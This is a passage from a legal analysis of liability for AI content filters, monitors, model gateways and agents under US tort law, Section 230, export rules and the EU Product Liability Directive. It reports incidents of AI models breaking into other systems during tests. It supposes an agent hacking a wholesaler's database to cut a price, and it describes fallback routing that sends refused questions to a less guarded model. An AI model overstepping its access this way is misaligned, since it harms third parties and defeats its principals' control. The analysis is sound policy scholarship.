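A suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University is closer to the Tumbler Ridge cases. A widow alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack that killed her husband. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company has asked a federal court to dismiss the case because it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the shooting. OpenAI has also raised the First Amendment, but the widow argues that it cannot shield the company's conduct, according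 to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. In the Tumbler Ridge cases, OpenAI would find it harder to claim that it did not know of the danger, because it had already banned the user.

### When the monitor is an outside vendor

Section 324A requires the defendant to have provided services to another. An outside vendor plainly does this, while an AI company that monitors its own system can dispute that it does, so the pharmacy's filter vendor is more exposed to liability than OpenAI on this requirement. The patient must still prove one of the section's three conditions, each of which applies to a different kind of accident.

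Suppose the pharmacy also pays the vendor to have staff read flagged conversations. A patient writes that he is saving his tablets to poison his former wife, whom he names. The vendor's reviewer reads the message and means to tell the pharmacy, but forgets. The patient then poisons his former wife.

**Increased risk** is hard to prove when a filter or monitor misses something, because courts often compare what happened with what would have happened if the defendant had never offered the service. The wrong methotrexate dose would still have reached the patient if there had been no filter, and nobody at the vendor would have read the threat if there had been no monitor. The man with paracetamol poisoning has a better argument, because the filter stopped his question from reaching a model that might have told him to go to hospital. He would have to show that the model would probably have given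 the right advice, and the vendor could still invoke Section 230(c)(2).

**Taking over the pharmacy's duty** depends on what the pharmacy owed and how much of it the vendor agreed to perform. A pharmacy that advises patients about medicines probably owes them reasonable care in doing so. The methotrexate patient could argue that the vendor took on part of this duty if it agreed to check doses, but probably not if it agreed only to screen for hate, violence and self-harm.

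The former wife has a more basic problem, because the pharmacy may have owed her no duty to control its patient, which would leave the vendor no duty to take over. A court would first have to decide whether the pharmacy's relationship with the patient resembles a therapist's.

**Reliance** may be the best argument in the methotrexate case. The patient did not know that the filter existed, so she could not have relied on it, but the pharmacy's reliance also counts. Perhaps a pharmacist used to read a sample of answers every morning, and the pharmacy stopped this after the vendor's salesperson said the software made it unnecessary. If the pharmacist would probably have caught the error, the patient was harmed because the pharmacy relied on the vendor. She would have much weaker evidence of reliance if the pharmacy had never had or planned such checks.

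The vendor's contract helps define the vendor's task. A clause stating that the service does not assess medical accuracy would therefore help the vendor defend a claim by the methotrexate patient, even though she never signed the contract. But a cap on damages normally limits what the pharmacy can recover, not what an injured outsider can. If the vendor's reviewers regularly telephone the pharmacy about dangerous doses, a court might find that the vendor had taken on more than the contract required.

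Some states are reluctant to let outsiders sue over a contractor's work. In *Espinal v. Melville Snow Contractors* (2002), a woman who slipped on ice in a car park sued the company the owner had hired to clear snow. New York's highest court held that the contract alone did not create a duty to her. It recognised exceptions where a contractor creates or worsens a danger, where the injured person relies on the contractor's continued work, or where the contractor entirely takes over the owner's duty to keep the premises safe. A filter vendor whose customer chooses the categories and writes the refusal message has not taken over the customer's whole duty. New York's reliance exception is also narrower than section 324A because the injured person must have relied on the contractor's work, and the customer's reliance is not enough.

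If the vendor owes the former wife a duty, it could probably meet that duty by promptly telling the pharmacy. The vendor may see only an account number, while the pharmacy knows the patient's name and address. The pharmacy would then have to decide whether to call the police or warn the former wife.

### Protection under Section 230

A patient who satisfies section 324A may still lose because of Section 230. In *Barnes v. Yahoo!* (2009), a woman's former boyfriend posted fake profiles of her with nude photographs. A Yahoo employee promised to have them removed, but the company left them online for about two months. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 barred her claim for negligent undertaking, because removing other people's posts is what a publisher does. The court allowed a separate claim based on the broken promise.

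*Barnes* is a serious obstacle for the methotrexate patient if a court treats the answer as someone else's words, because she accuses the vendor of failing to stop the answer and the vendor promised her nothing. The vendor did make a promise to the pharmacy, so the pharmacy has a better claim against the vendor than she does.

The former wife's prospects are better. In *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016), the Ninth Circuit let a woman sue a modelling website for failing to warn her about two men who used it to find victims. The company allegedly knew about the men from an outside source, and a warning would not have required it to remove or check any posts. The former wife's case differs significantly because the vendor learned of the danger by reading a patient's message. But like Doe, she complains about a missing warning, not about a message that the vendor should have blocked.

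### Does liability punish companies for helping?

Companies can reasonably object that these rules penalise those that try to protect people. If a gateway that reads no conversations owes strangers nothing, while one that hires investigators risks 37 lawsuits, a cautious lawyer might advise against hiring investigators. Lior accepts that an overly broad duty could encourage companies to stop monitoring, though she expects courts to reject wilful blindness. Like the knowledge standard, rejecting wilful blindness does little to address a company that has never monitored anyone.

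Section 324A requires reasonable care in the task the company accepted, so a careful monitor that misses a threat is not liable merely because someone was hurt. It also largely limits liability to cases where the service left people worse off, displaced another safeguard or took over an existing duty. For example, if a pharmacy dismisses its reviewer because a company promised protection it doesn't provide, patients may be less safe than if nobody had offered to help.

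The objection also has less force for an independent monitoring vendor, because it would lose its business if it stopped monitoring to avoid liability. It is more likely to promise less. Narrower promises would be useful if they showed the pharmacy which risks remained uncovered, but harmful if the vendor kept the word "safe" in its advertisements and put the exclusions in the small print. The objection is strongest for an AI company that monitors its own product, because it can more easily cut back on monitoring.

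### The privacy cost of reporting

A duty to report suspected violence would affect many people who are not dangerous. In the earlier example of 10 million conversations, a good classifier found 95 real threats but also raised about 10,000 false alarms. Sending every flag to the police would expose thousands of novelists, angry spouses and frightened patients, and leave the police little time for each case. Human review would remove many errors, but Lior points out that even trained psychotherapists struggle to predict violence.

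People may also stop confiding in a service that might report them, or move to one that monitors less. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says Van Rootselaar's use of ChatGPT fell by more than 90 percent after she wrote that she disliked its newer updates and would use another AI model. This is a defendant's account of one user, but it illustrates how a person can stop using a monitored service without becoming less dangerous.

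Lior argues that a duty to warn may suit AI companies better than it suits therapists, because users have weaker rights to confidentiality. Those weaker rights make disclosure legally easier without making the conversations less sensitive. The argument is also weaker for the pharmacy, because its patients have good reason to expect confidentiality.

Letting each company decide whether to report threats also has drawbacks. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the only people looking at safety systems are those who profit from them. He favours requiring companies to report violent threats. A legal standard would at least let outsiders judge a company's decision not to call the police against something other than its own policy.

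Lawmakers can require companies to report harmful material without requiring them to search everyone's messages. Under American federal law, online services must report apparent child sexual abuse material they know about, but they don't have to look for it. Leaving out a duty to search also reduces a constitutional problem, because the Fourth Amendment restricts government searches, and a company that the government compels to search may count as the government's agent.

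The EU has a similar rule for threats to life. Under Article 18 of the Digital Services Act, a hosting service must promptly inform the authorities when it becomes aware of information suggesting that a crime threatening someone's life or safety has happened or is likely to happen. The rule does not require a named victim, so it could apply to a threat against an unnamed child like the one in *Thompson*. It applies only to hosting services, and it is uncertain which AI services qualify.

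Lior favours a narrow duty that would arise only once a classifier has flagged a conversation. If the duty were limited further to threats that a trained employee has read and judged credible, it would spare most of the 10,000 harmless users and still cover Tumbler Ridge, if the plaintiffs' account is correct. But a company could avoid this duty by employing no reviewers, so lawmakers would also have to decide which services must have them.

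## Choosing the model and the customer: duties of routers and resellers

A router can cause harm without writing or editing any text. In the methotrexate accident, the gateway switched to a smaller model. Without that switch, the patient would have been safer, because she would have seen the large model's refusal and might have telephoned a pharmacist. Removing the filter would not have made her any safer.

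In America, the gateway could respond to her claim by arguing that choosing between answers is a publisher's role. No court appears to have ruled on careless routing, so ordinary negligence law is the best guide.

### How routing changes the risk

Routing by price does little harm when a patient asks about opening hours, and the savings may let the pharmacy afford a better model for harder questions. But the cheapest offer of a model may come from a host other than its developer, with different safeguards. When a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, other companies can run it without the filters and monitors that the developer uses on its own service. Some hosts also compress models to cut costs, which can make them less accurate.

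Routing by task can reduce risk if the gateway sends every question that names a drug to a model the pharmacy has tested on medicines. It can increase risk if the software chooses a model by how difficult the question is rather than by how dangerous a wrong answer would be. A router that reserves its best model for complicated requests may send "How often do I take my methotrexate?" to the cheapest one, because the question and its answer are both short.

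Switching to a second model during an outage keeps the service running, which matters to a patient with an urgent question. The main danger is that nobody has tested the second model for the job. A pharmacy might spend months testing its assistant with one model, then have an untested model answer every patient for a night.

A fallback after a refusal is riskier because a larger share of the questions that reach the second model are dangerous. Suppose patients ask 10,000 questions, of which 100 are dangerous and should go to a pharmacist. The large model refuses 80 of those 100 and wrongly refuses 2 percent of the rest, or 198. The smaller model then receives 278 questions, and 29 percent of them are dangerous, compared with 1 percent of the original questions. If it refuses only half of the dangerous ones, the assistant answers 60 dangerous questions instead of 20.

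The same fallback could also get answers for 198 patients whose questions the large model had wrongly refused. A gateway that never retried refusals would lose that benefit. How much that loss matters depends on the customer. A pharmacy can offer patients a pharmacist instead, while a novelist whose first model refuses to write a murder scene can probably use a second model safely.

### What a careful gateway would have done

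American courts often judge care by comparing the burden of a precaution with the likelihood and seriousness of the harm it would prevent. The gateway could have treated refusals and outages separately, and retried refusals only for customers who asked for it. This would have been a small burden, because the gateway must already have recognised the refusal in order to switch models.

Testing the smaller model on medicines would have cost much more. A gateway with thousands of customers can't test every model for every trade, and it may not know that this customer is a pharmacy. It could reasonably leave the testing to the pharmacy, but only if the pharmacy knew testing was needed. The gateway should therefore have disclosed that refusals trigger the fallback, that the second model may have different safeguards, and which model wrote each answer. If its sales staff had helped set up the assistant,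 a court could expect more, such as a warning against that pair of models.

A useful log would record which model the pharmacy requested, why the gateway switched, which model and version answered, and who had chosen the settings in effect. It could do this without storing the patient's words. If the log omitted the reason for the switch, the patient would struggle to prove that a refusal came first. The pharmacy would also be unable to tell that its smaller model was answering the questions its larger one had declined.

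The gateway's best defence is that the pharmacy wrote the fallback list and knew its patients. That defence is strong if the pharmacy deliberately chose to retry refusals, but weak if retrying was a default that the documentation mentioned in passing. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* notes that developers know how their models tend to fail but not how customers will use them, while customers know how they use the models but may not know how they fail. A gateway deals with both developers and customers, so it is often well placed to pass on a warning.

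### One account, many customers

Gateways choose which customers to serve as well as which model replies. A gateway often buys access from a model provider through its own account and resells it. The provider then sees a single account, whether the requests come from a pharmacy, a novelist or a fraudster targeting pensioners. Only the gateway can tell these customers apart, and it may know little more about each than an email address and a payment card.

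Pooling makes the provider's monitoring less useful. If the provider flags 50 fraudulent letters, it can't tell whether one customer wrote them all. It can suspend the whole gateway, which would cut off the pharmacy too, or it can leave the fraudster alone. Even if the gateway removes him, he may return under another name.

A gateway can solve part of this problem without naming anyone by giving each customer a random code and attaching it to that customer's requests. The provider can then count flags for each code and report the worst ones to the gateway, which can look up the account, examine the evidence and decide what to do. If a customer is also a reseller, it needs to pass on codes for its own customers, or the provider won't be able to tell them apart.

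Gateways should also send abuse reports to providers. A gateway that catches the fraudster using one provider's model could warn the other providers whose models he has used. Both kinds of report need human review, because a false alarm could otherwise cut off an innocent customer from many models at once.

### Checking customers

Banks must verify who their customers are, and several researchers have proposed similar rules for AI. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) recommended that the US government introduce such checks at companies that rent out computing power, as Microsoft had already proposed. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) expanded the idea into four roles for these companies: protecting customers' AI systems from theft, recording how much computing power each customer uses, verifying customers'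 identities and activities, and restricting access for those who break the rules. Airlines already do something similar when they check passengers' identities and refuse boarding.

The proposal works because training one of the most capable models takes so much computing power that a provider can identify the few relevant customers from billing records and basic technical data, without reading their code. Heim and colleagues have in mind workloads that cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. Their definition of a compute provider excludes services that sell access to ready-made models, though they add that the same roles could help if governments wanted to regulate those services.

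Gateways could keep records, verify customers and restrict access, but the argument for requiring this is weaker. A fraudster can produce thousands of letters for a few dollars, so his usage looks like anyone else's. To find him, a gateway would have to look at what its customers write or who they are. Heim and colleagues point out that privacy law protects individuals' data more strictly than companies' data, which makes large developers easier to check. Once a gateway has verified the pharmacy, it has little reason to identify the patients who use the pharmacy's account.

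Model marketplaces, sites where people upload AI models for others to download or run, have tried restricting models instead of customers. *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) describes a case from 2022. The YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained a model on posts from a notoriously hateful section of the forum 4chan, used it to post more than 30,000 messages there, and uploaded it to the marketplace Hugging Face, which had no policy for this. The company's chief executive first offered to keep the model online if Kilcher added warnings and disabled the features that let visitors try it in a browser or deploy it with one click. Staff later blocked access completely. One user objected that a model is a tool. Researchers might, for example, use this one to study how to detect abuse.

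Gorwa and Veale argue that marketplaces fell between the laws on platforms and the laws on AI, and so regulated themselves. They found marketplaces experimenting with licences and restricted access. Their case studies cover three sites and cannot show how much harm these measures prevented. Marketplaces and gateways have become more alike since then, because Hugging Face now passes users' requests to outside companies that run the models.

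The chief executive's first offer suggests a compromise. A gateway could let anyone use a well-guarded model, require an identity check for a model with few safeguards, and never automatically fall back on the second kind. A small customer with ordinary needs could then use the gateway without an identity check.

### The chip rule

American export law already requires some suppliers of computing power to find out who is behind their customers. Heim and colleagues' main example was President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which called for identity checks on foreign cloud customers. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but his administration has since introduced its own checks to limit China's access to advanced chips.

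*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, reports that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that export rules did not cover computing power supplied remotely. On that view, a Chinese company could use restricted chips in another country's data centre. A rule published in the Federal Register in January 2026 addressed part of this gap by making rigorous customer checks against unauthorised remote access a condition of certain chip exports to China.

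The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, goes further. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will use advanced AI chips to supply significant computing power to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau, China or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers indirect access, and data centres and chip exporters must investigate who owns or controls their customers. A data centre that starts serving such a company after the chips arrive also needs a licence, and those already serving one have 90 days to get it. The rule exempts recommendation systems of the kind that online shops and social media companies use.

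The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", in one data centre or several linked ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, so a business that rents a handful is well below it. Under export law, a company knows something if it is aware that it is highly probable, and regulators can infer that awareness when the company deliberately avoids the facts. A data centre operator therefore takes a risk if it chooses not to ask who a reseller's customers are.

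Regulators have a practical reason to focus on suppliers of access. Heim and Egan's *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service* explains that an exporter controls where a chip goes first but has no direct control over where it goes next, while a cloud company can still restrict a customer's access.

The rule would not help the pensioners, because the location of a customer's parent company does not show whether the customer is committing fraud. The rule is probably not aimed at a gateway that owns no chips and only sells models' answers, although the gateway's host might demand customer details by contract. It is useful as a precedent because it requires a supplier to look past a reseller to the reseller's customers, and specifies what the supplier must find out and how large a customer must be for the requirement to apply.

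### What checks cost

Identity checks create a store of documents that thieves can steal, and they can link a person's name to everything they ask. Lu (2025) warns in *Compute Monitoring* of constitutional problems if the US government requires access to users' encrypted data or makes compute providers build ways to decrypt it. A rule that requires only names and billing records would intrude much less than one that makes gateways read conversations.

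The expense would hurt small customers most. If a check costs $30, a company that spends $50,000 a month will hardly notice, but a student may spend less than that in a year. Gateways might turn away customers who bring in less than the check costs, as well as people who lack standard documents.

Large hosts would gain an advantage because they already have compliance staff and verified business customers. They also often compete with gateways. If a gateway had to give a model provider its customers' names, the provider could approach those customers directly. Using random codes instead of names would largely avoid this problem. Heim and colleagues expect their proposal to have little effect on competition, but only because it covers very large workloads. That reasoning would not apply to a rule for every gateway.

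These costs make full identity checks for everyone hard to justify. A reasonable minimum would be a working payment method, a code for each customer and a contact who answers abuse reports. Fuller checks make more sense for customers who want weakly guarded models and for resellers, because each reseller brings a pool of unknown customers.

### Relaying an agent's actions

Some customers use gateways to run AI agents, which can visit websites and buy things on a person's behalf. If an agent visits a website without permission, a court has to decide who accessed the site.

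The AI company Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an optional assistant that can shop for its user. The assistant sends screenshots of the user's browser to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the assistant out of its store, then sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. The Act penalises anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. A trial judge granted Amazon an injunction in March 2026.

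The Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction on 4 August. Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, concluded that Amazon was unlikely to win because the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. The Act applies to "whoever" gains access, and he considered the assistant a tool, not a person. Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly, and receiving screenshots and sending instructions did not by themselves count as entering Amazon's system. He also worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary shoppers criminally liable for helping Perplexity.

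The Ninth Circuit was the first federal appeals court to consider how the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies to AI agents, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that the court rejected another attempt by Amazon to block Perplexity in September.

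A gateway that only relays messages between a user's agent and a model seems to have a better defence than Perplexity, because it did not build the agent or work out the instructions. A company that runs the agent's browser on its own servers is more exposed, because those servers contact the website directly. Smith also left open whether a company could control an agent closely enough to gain entry through it. The Ninth Circuit had earlier held Power Ventures, a social media aggregator, liable under the same Act because it kept causing promotional messages to appear on Facebook after Facebook told it to stop.

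Treating the user as the one who gains access works less well when an agent does something its user never wanted. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* explains that the user sets the goal but the agent chooses the means. Suppose a pharmacy tells its agent to reorder a drug, and the agent breaks into a wholesaler's database to find a lower price. The pharmacy did not intend the break-in and the gateway only relayed the commands, so perhaps nobody violated the Act.

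Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) discusses real incidents, disclosed in July, in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. It reports that commentators, too, generally think hacking liability is unlikely, partly because no human decided to break in.

The wholesaler could still sue for negligence, because Smith expressly did not decide whether Perplexity could avoid tort claims over its assistant's actions. It might argue that the pharmacy gave the agent too much freedom or, if the gateway's monitor had flagged the attack, that the gateway should have acted. Websites can also restrict agents through their terms of service with users. Even a gateway with a good defence to a hacking claim therefore has reason to record which customer's agent issued each command, and to be able to stop one agent without cutting off the others.

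## Liability for a defective filter

Under strict product liability, the methotrexate patient would not have to prove that a company was careless, which is hard to do when most of the evidence is on that company's servers. The usual justification is that manufacturers can find faults more easily than customers, and can spread the cost of accidents across everything they sell.

European countries have had such a rule since the 1980s, but lawyers disagreed about whether it covered software. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) settles the question by including software in its definition of a product, whether customers install it or use it over the internet. A vendor that runs a filter on its own servers and rents out access is therefore a manufacturer, and so is the developer of an AI system.

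The new rules cover products that reach the EU market after 8 December 2026. In May, the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the date from 9 December. Older products stay under the previous law unless somebody substantially modifies them. A modification normally counts as substantial if it changes the product's performance or purpose in a way the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee, and changes or increases the danger. Adding dose checks to an old hate-speech filter might qualify, but routine retraining probably would not.

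A directive takes effect through national laws, and many countries are late in passing them. About four months before the deadline, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven that had taken first steps and five, including Spain and Greece, with no known progress. Germany's parliament has since passed its law, which was published on 27 October, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). Austria still had only a ministry's draft on 4 December. A patient in a late country must sue a private company under existing national law, because she cannot sue it under the Directive itself. Judges have to interpret the national law in line with the Directive as far as that law's wording allows.

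### Is a wrong answer a product?

The patient's injury came from the information in a sentence, and the Directive's recitals exclude information from the definition of a product. The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar result under the old law in *VI v Krone-Verlag* (2021). An Austrian newspaper had advised readers with rheumatic pain to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

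The pharmacy could argue that "once a day" is the same kind of mistake. The patient could reply that her complaint is about the software that wrote the sentence, and the recitals recognise that software can cause damage when it runs. Courts have not yet decided which view is right. The pharmacy's argument is less useful to the filter vendor, because the vendor's software gives no advice. The patient's complaint against the vendor is that software meant to block dangerous text failed to block it.

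### Component, related service or separate product

The pharmacy is the manufacturer of the assistant because it had the assistant built and put its own name on it. This is true even though patients use the assistant for free. The filter is a component, which means any item, tangible or not, that forms part of a product or connects to it.

A related service is a digital service without which a product could not perform one of its functions, such as the traffic data in a satellite navigation system. The assistant can answer questions without a filter, so the filter is a related service only if screening answers counts as one of the assistant's functions. This classification matters little, because the Directive treats related services as components too. The filter is also a product in its own right, since it is software that the vendor sells separately. Staff who read flagged conversations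 provide an ordinary service, which the Directive does not cover.

The manufacturer of a product is liable for a defective component if it controlled the component's integration, either by connecting the component itself or by authorising somebody else to. The pharmacy chose the filter and connected it, so it would be liable, alongside the filter vendor, if a defect in the filter made the assistant unsafe. If the assistant instead allowed outside software to connect, and a patient's employer attached a filter, the pharmacy would not have consented to that filter simply by leaving the connection open. The patient could still sue the filter's manufacturer.

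A manufacturer also keeps control of its software for as long as it can supply updates, so a vendor that updates its classifiers automatically, as AWS does, keeps control long after the sale. A company that sells another firm's filter under its own brand also counts as a manufacturer. So does a commercial vendor that builds a free open-source classifier into its product, and it is liable for defects in that classifier even if the volunteers who wrote it are exempt.

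In the original accident, the filter vendor has a strong defence. A component manufacturer is not liable if the fault lies in the design of the finished product, or in instructions from that product's manufacturer. The pharmacy had bought a filter for hate, violence and self-harm and used it to guard medical advice. The lack of a dose check was a fault in the pharmacy's design, so the patient has a much better claim against the pharmacy. The vendor would have a much weaker defence if it had sold the pharmacy a filter designed to catch dangerous doses.

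### Proof and defences

Suppose the vendor did sell a medication filter, and the filter let through the answer about daily tablets. Once the patient presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must order the vendor to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, but only as far as is necessary and proportionate. She could ask for the filter's score for the answer, the threshold in force that day and the results of the vendor's tests on drug names. The judge can protect trade secrets and require the vendor to present technical material in a form the patient can understand.

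The court must presume that the filter was defective in any of three situations:

- the vendor fails to disclose the evidence;
- the filter broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, such as a rule for safety components under the AI Act;
- the filter obviously malfunctioned, like a glass bottle that explodes in normal use.

If the patient proves a defect and her injury is of a kind that such defects typically cause, the court presumes that the defect caused it. In technically complex cases where proving the defect or the causal link would be excessively difficult, the court presumes it once she shows that it is likely. One example in the recitals is a claimant who would otherwise have to explain how an AI system works internally. The vendor can try to rebut any of these presumptions. Reed Smith notes that the Finnish and Swedish proposals use less demanding wording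 for the required difficulty, and that courts may have to decide whether the Directive allows this.

Missing logs could weaken the patient's position. The vendor must disclose only the evidence it has, so a vendor that kept no record of the answer has nothing to hand over. A product's failure to keep logs creates a presumption of defect only if another law required the logs. Otherwise, the patient would have to rely on the rule for excessively difficult cases.

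The vendor has few general defences. It can avoid liability by proving that the defect was undiscoverable, but courts judge this by the most advanced knowledge available, not by what the vendor knew. AI developers know that classifiers miss some paraphrases, so this defence would seldom help. According to Reed Smith, Finland will continue to exclude this defence. A manufacturer can also argue that the defect arose after the sale, but that argument fails if the cause was software, an update or the lack of a safety update within the manufacturer's control.

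### A claim for €300,000

The patient can recover medical costs and lost income, and compensation for pain and suffering if national law allows it. Gibson Dunn's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that the new regime sets no financial cap on personal injury claims. The vendor's contract with the pharmacy cannot reduce what the vendor owes her.

Suppose her losses are €300,000 and a court finds the assistant, the model and the medication filter all defective. The gateway is not liable, because the pharmacy deliberately instructed it to retry refusals. The other three companies are jointly and severally liable, so the patient can collect the whole sum from any one of them. The company that pays can then seek recourse, meaning contributions from the others, under national law. Assume the court sets the final shares at €150,000 for the pharmacy, €60,000 for the model provider and €90,000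 for the filter vendor.

Under the Directive's special rule for small software makers, the pharmacy can agree by contract not to seek recourse from the vendor if the vendor was a small enterprise when it put the filter on the market. A small enterprise has fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or total assets, counting linked companies. The table shows what each company finally bears.

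| | Pharmacy | Model provider | Filter vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient collects from the pharmacy, with normal recourse | €150,000 | €60,000 | €90,000 |
| Patient collects from the pharmacy, which has waived recourse | €240,000 | €60,000 | €0 |
| Patient collects from the vendor, and the pharmacy has waived recourse | €150,000 | €60,000 | €90,000 |

The vendor gets less protection in the third case because the waiver binds only the pharmacy. The patient can still demand €300,000 from the vendor, which would then recover €210,000 from the other two companies. To avoid bearing the remaining €90,000, the vendor would need the pharmacy to promise separately to reimburse it. The model provider never agreed to a waiver, so it could also seek a contribution from the vendor.

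The rule helps a small vendor only if its customers will sign the waiver. A cautious pharmacy might prefer a large vendor that doesn't ask for one and can afford to pay its share.

### Losses from a wrongful block

The man with paracetamol poisoning suffered a physical injury, so his claim can fall within the Directive. He would have to prove that a filter that cuts off a patient in an emergency lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and that he would otherwise have reached hospital in time. The pharmacy's message may be the more obvious defect, because adding an emergency number to the apology would have taken almost no effort.

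Most wrongful blocks injure nobody. If a filter blocks a novelist's murder scene and she loses a week's work, or it makes a shop's AI assistant turn away customers, the loss is purely economic, and the Directive does not cover it. The shop could not claim in any case, because only natural persons have the right to compensation.

Privacy violations and discrimination do not trigger liability under the Directive either. This excludes the patient whose innocent question is read by a human reviewer, and people whose dialect a filter blocks more often than other dialects. Distress counts only if it amounts to a medically recognised condition. The Directive covers the destruction of personal data, such as when faulty software deletes a patient's health diary, but it excludes data used for professional purposes, so the novelist could not claim for a lost manuscript.

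People with these losses, and the pensioners who lose their savings to a fraudster, must rely on other law, such as contract, data protection, equality law or national rules on fault. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate law to make fault-based claims over AI easier to prove, but later withdrew the proposal. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in October that EU lawmakers were split over bringing such rules back. For now, product liability gives vendors a strong reason to reduce dangerous misses but a much weaker one to reduce wrongful blocks.

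### The American approach to components

American product liability is mostly state law. Courts generally recognise three kinds of defect: a unit that departs from its intended design, an unsafe design and an inadequate warning. In many states, someone who alleges an unsafe design must show that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the danger. This requirement makes the claim resemble negligence, because the court has to examine the choices the manufacturer could have made.

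The component-part doctrine limits the liability of companies that supply parts. The American Law Institute summarised it in section 5 of its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*. The supplier is liable if a defect in the component itself caused the harm. It is also liable if it substantially participated in integrating the component into the finished product, and the integration created the defect that caused the harm. The maker of a sound valve is not liable merely because a customer fits it to a badly designed boiler.

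A vendor whose hate-speech filter works as described would have a good defence if a pharmacy relied on it to catch wrong doses. The defence would be weaker if the vendor's engineers had designed the pharmacy's whole system and decided it did not need a dose check.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* applied the doctrine to an AI model. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI. She sued the company, its founders and Google, where the founders had worked on the technology. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed. Conway treated the app as a product to the extent that Garcia complained about defects in the app itself rather than ideas or expression within it. Conway also allowed the claim against Google as a component manufacturer, because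 Garcia had alleged that Google substantially participated in integrating its models into the app.

Conway ruled only on the allegations and did not find that Google had supplied a defective component. In January 2026 the parties agreed to settle, and no appeals court reviewed her reasoning. Garcia's claim also differs from the methotrexate patient's claim against the filter vendor, because Garcia alleged that the component helped produce the harmful conversations, while the patient alleges that the filter failed to stop one. But Conway's distinction between an app's design and its expression could help the patient, because how a filter screens answers is a matter of design. The vendor might still invoke Section 230.

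American courts still disagree about which digital technologies are products. Legal Theory Blog's *Duffourc on Liability for Product Behavior* (2026) reproduces the abstract of an article by law professor Mindy Duffourc, who cites a gambling app that was a product in one state but not in another. *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products*, from the American privacy group EPIC, describes a bill that would make chatbot providers strictly liable.

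Duffourc also identifies a difficulty that remains even if every court accepts that software is a product. AI systems exhibit behaviour, but the law has standards of behaviour only for people and companies, not for products. A court can check a kettle's wiring against its design, but it is harder to say how often a filter can be wrong before it is defective.

### What a perfect filter would require

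Under the Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that the public at large is entitled to expect, given the product's design, presentation, foreseeable use and intended users. If a product's purpose is to prevent damage, the court must also consider any failure to fulfil that purpose. The European Union gives the example of a smoke alarm, and a medication filter seems to be the same kind of product. A miss is therefore relevant evidence of a defect, but it does not automatically prove one, because the court must weigh all the circumstances.

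People can hardly be entitled to expect a filter to do the impossible. An exact filter would block every forbidden output and release every permitted one. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proves that, for a model that can produce any finite text, such a filter exists if and only if the rule it enforces is decidable. A rule is decidable if some algorithm can always work out whether a given text breaks it.

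If a rule is decidable, the algorithm that checks it can serve as an exact filter. Conversely, anyone with an exact filter could decide the rule by searching for a prompt that can produce the text in question and then checking whether the filter blocks it. An undecidable rule therefore has no exact filter. Any filter for it must also make infinitely many errors, because if there were only finitely many, an engineer could correct them with a list of exceptions and make the filter exact.

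A simple program can perfectly enforce a ban on a list of phrases, but a ban on all false statements of arithmetic, or on all computer programs that would do something harmful when run, is undecidable, which means no program can enforce it perfectly. A filter that catches everything an undecidable rule forbids must also block infinitely many permitted texts.

Exact enforcement may still be possible when a program runs, even though no filter can determine from the text of every possible program whether it will delete a patient's records. A monitor that checks each action before it happens can block every deletion command. A vendor could similarly promise that a pharmacy's agent will never order more than a set quantity of a drug, provided that every order passes through the monitor.

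The theorem gives vendors less of an excuse than it seems to. Chat answers have a maximum length, so an exact filter for them exists in principle, though it may be impractical to build. The theorem also concerns the number of possible texts, not how often a filter will err in use. Amer and colleagues show that, for any rule and any fixed pattern of use, some filter catches everything forbidden while blocking permitted answers as rarely as one likes, though there may be no general method for finding it.

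The vendor therefore could not use the theorem to show that its filter was bound to miss the methotrexate error. Software can look up the correct dosing interval for a known drug. It is harder to recognise the many ways a model might state the wrong one, but the vendor can test how well its filter does this.

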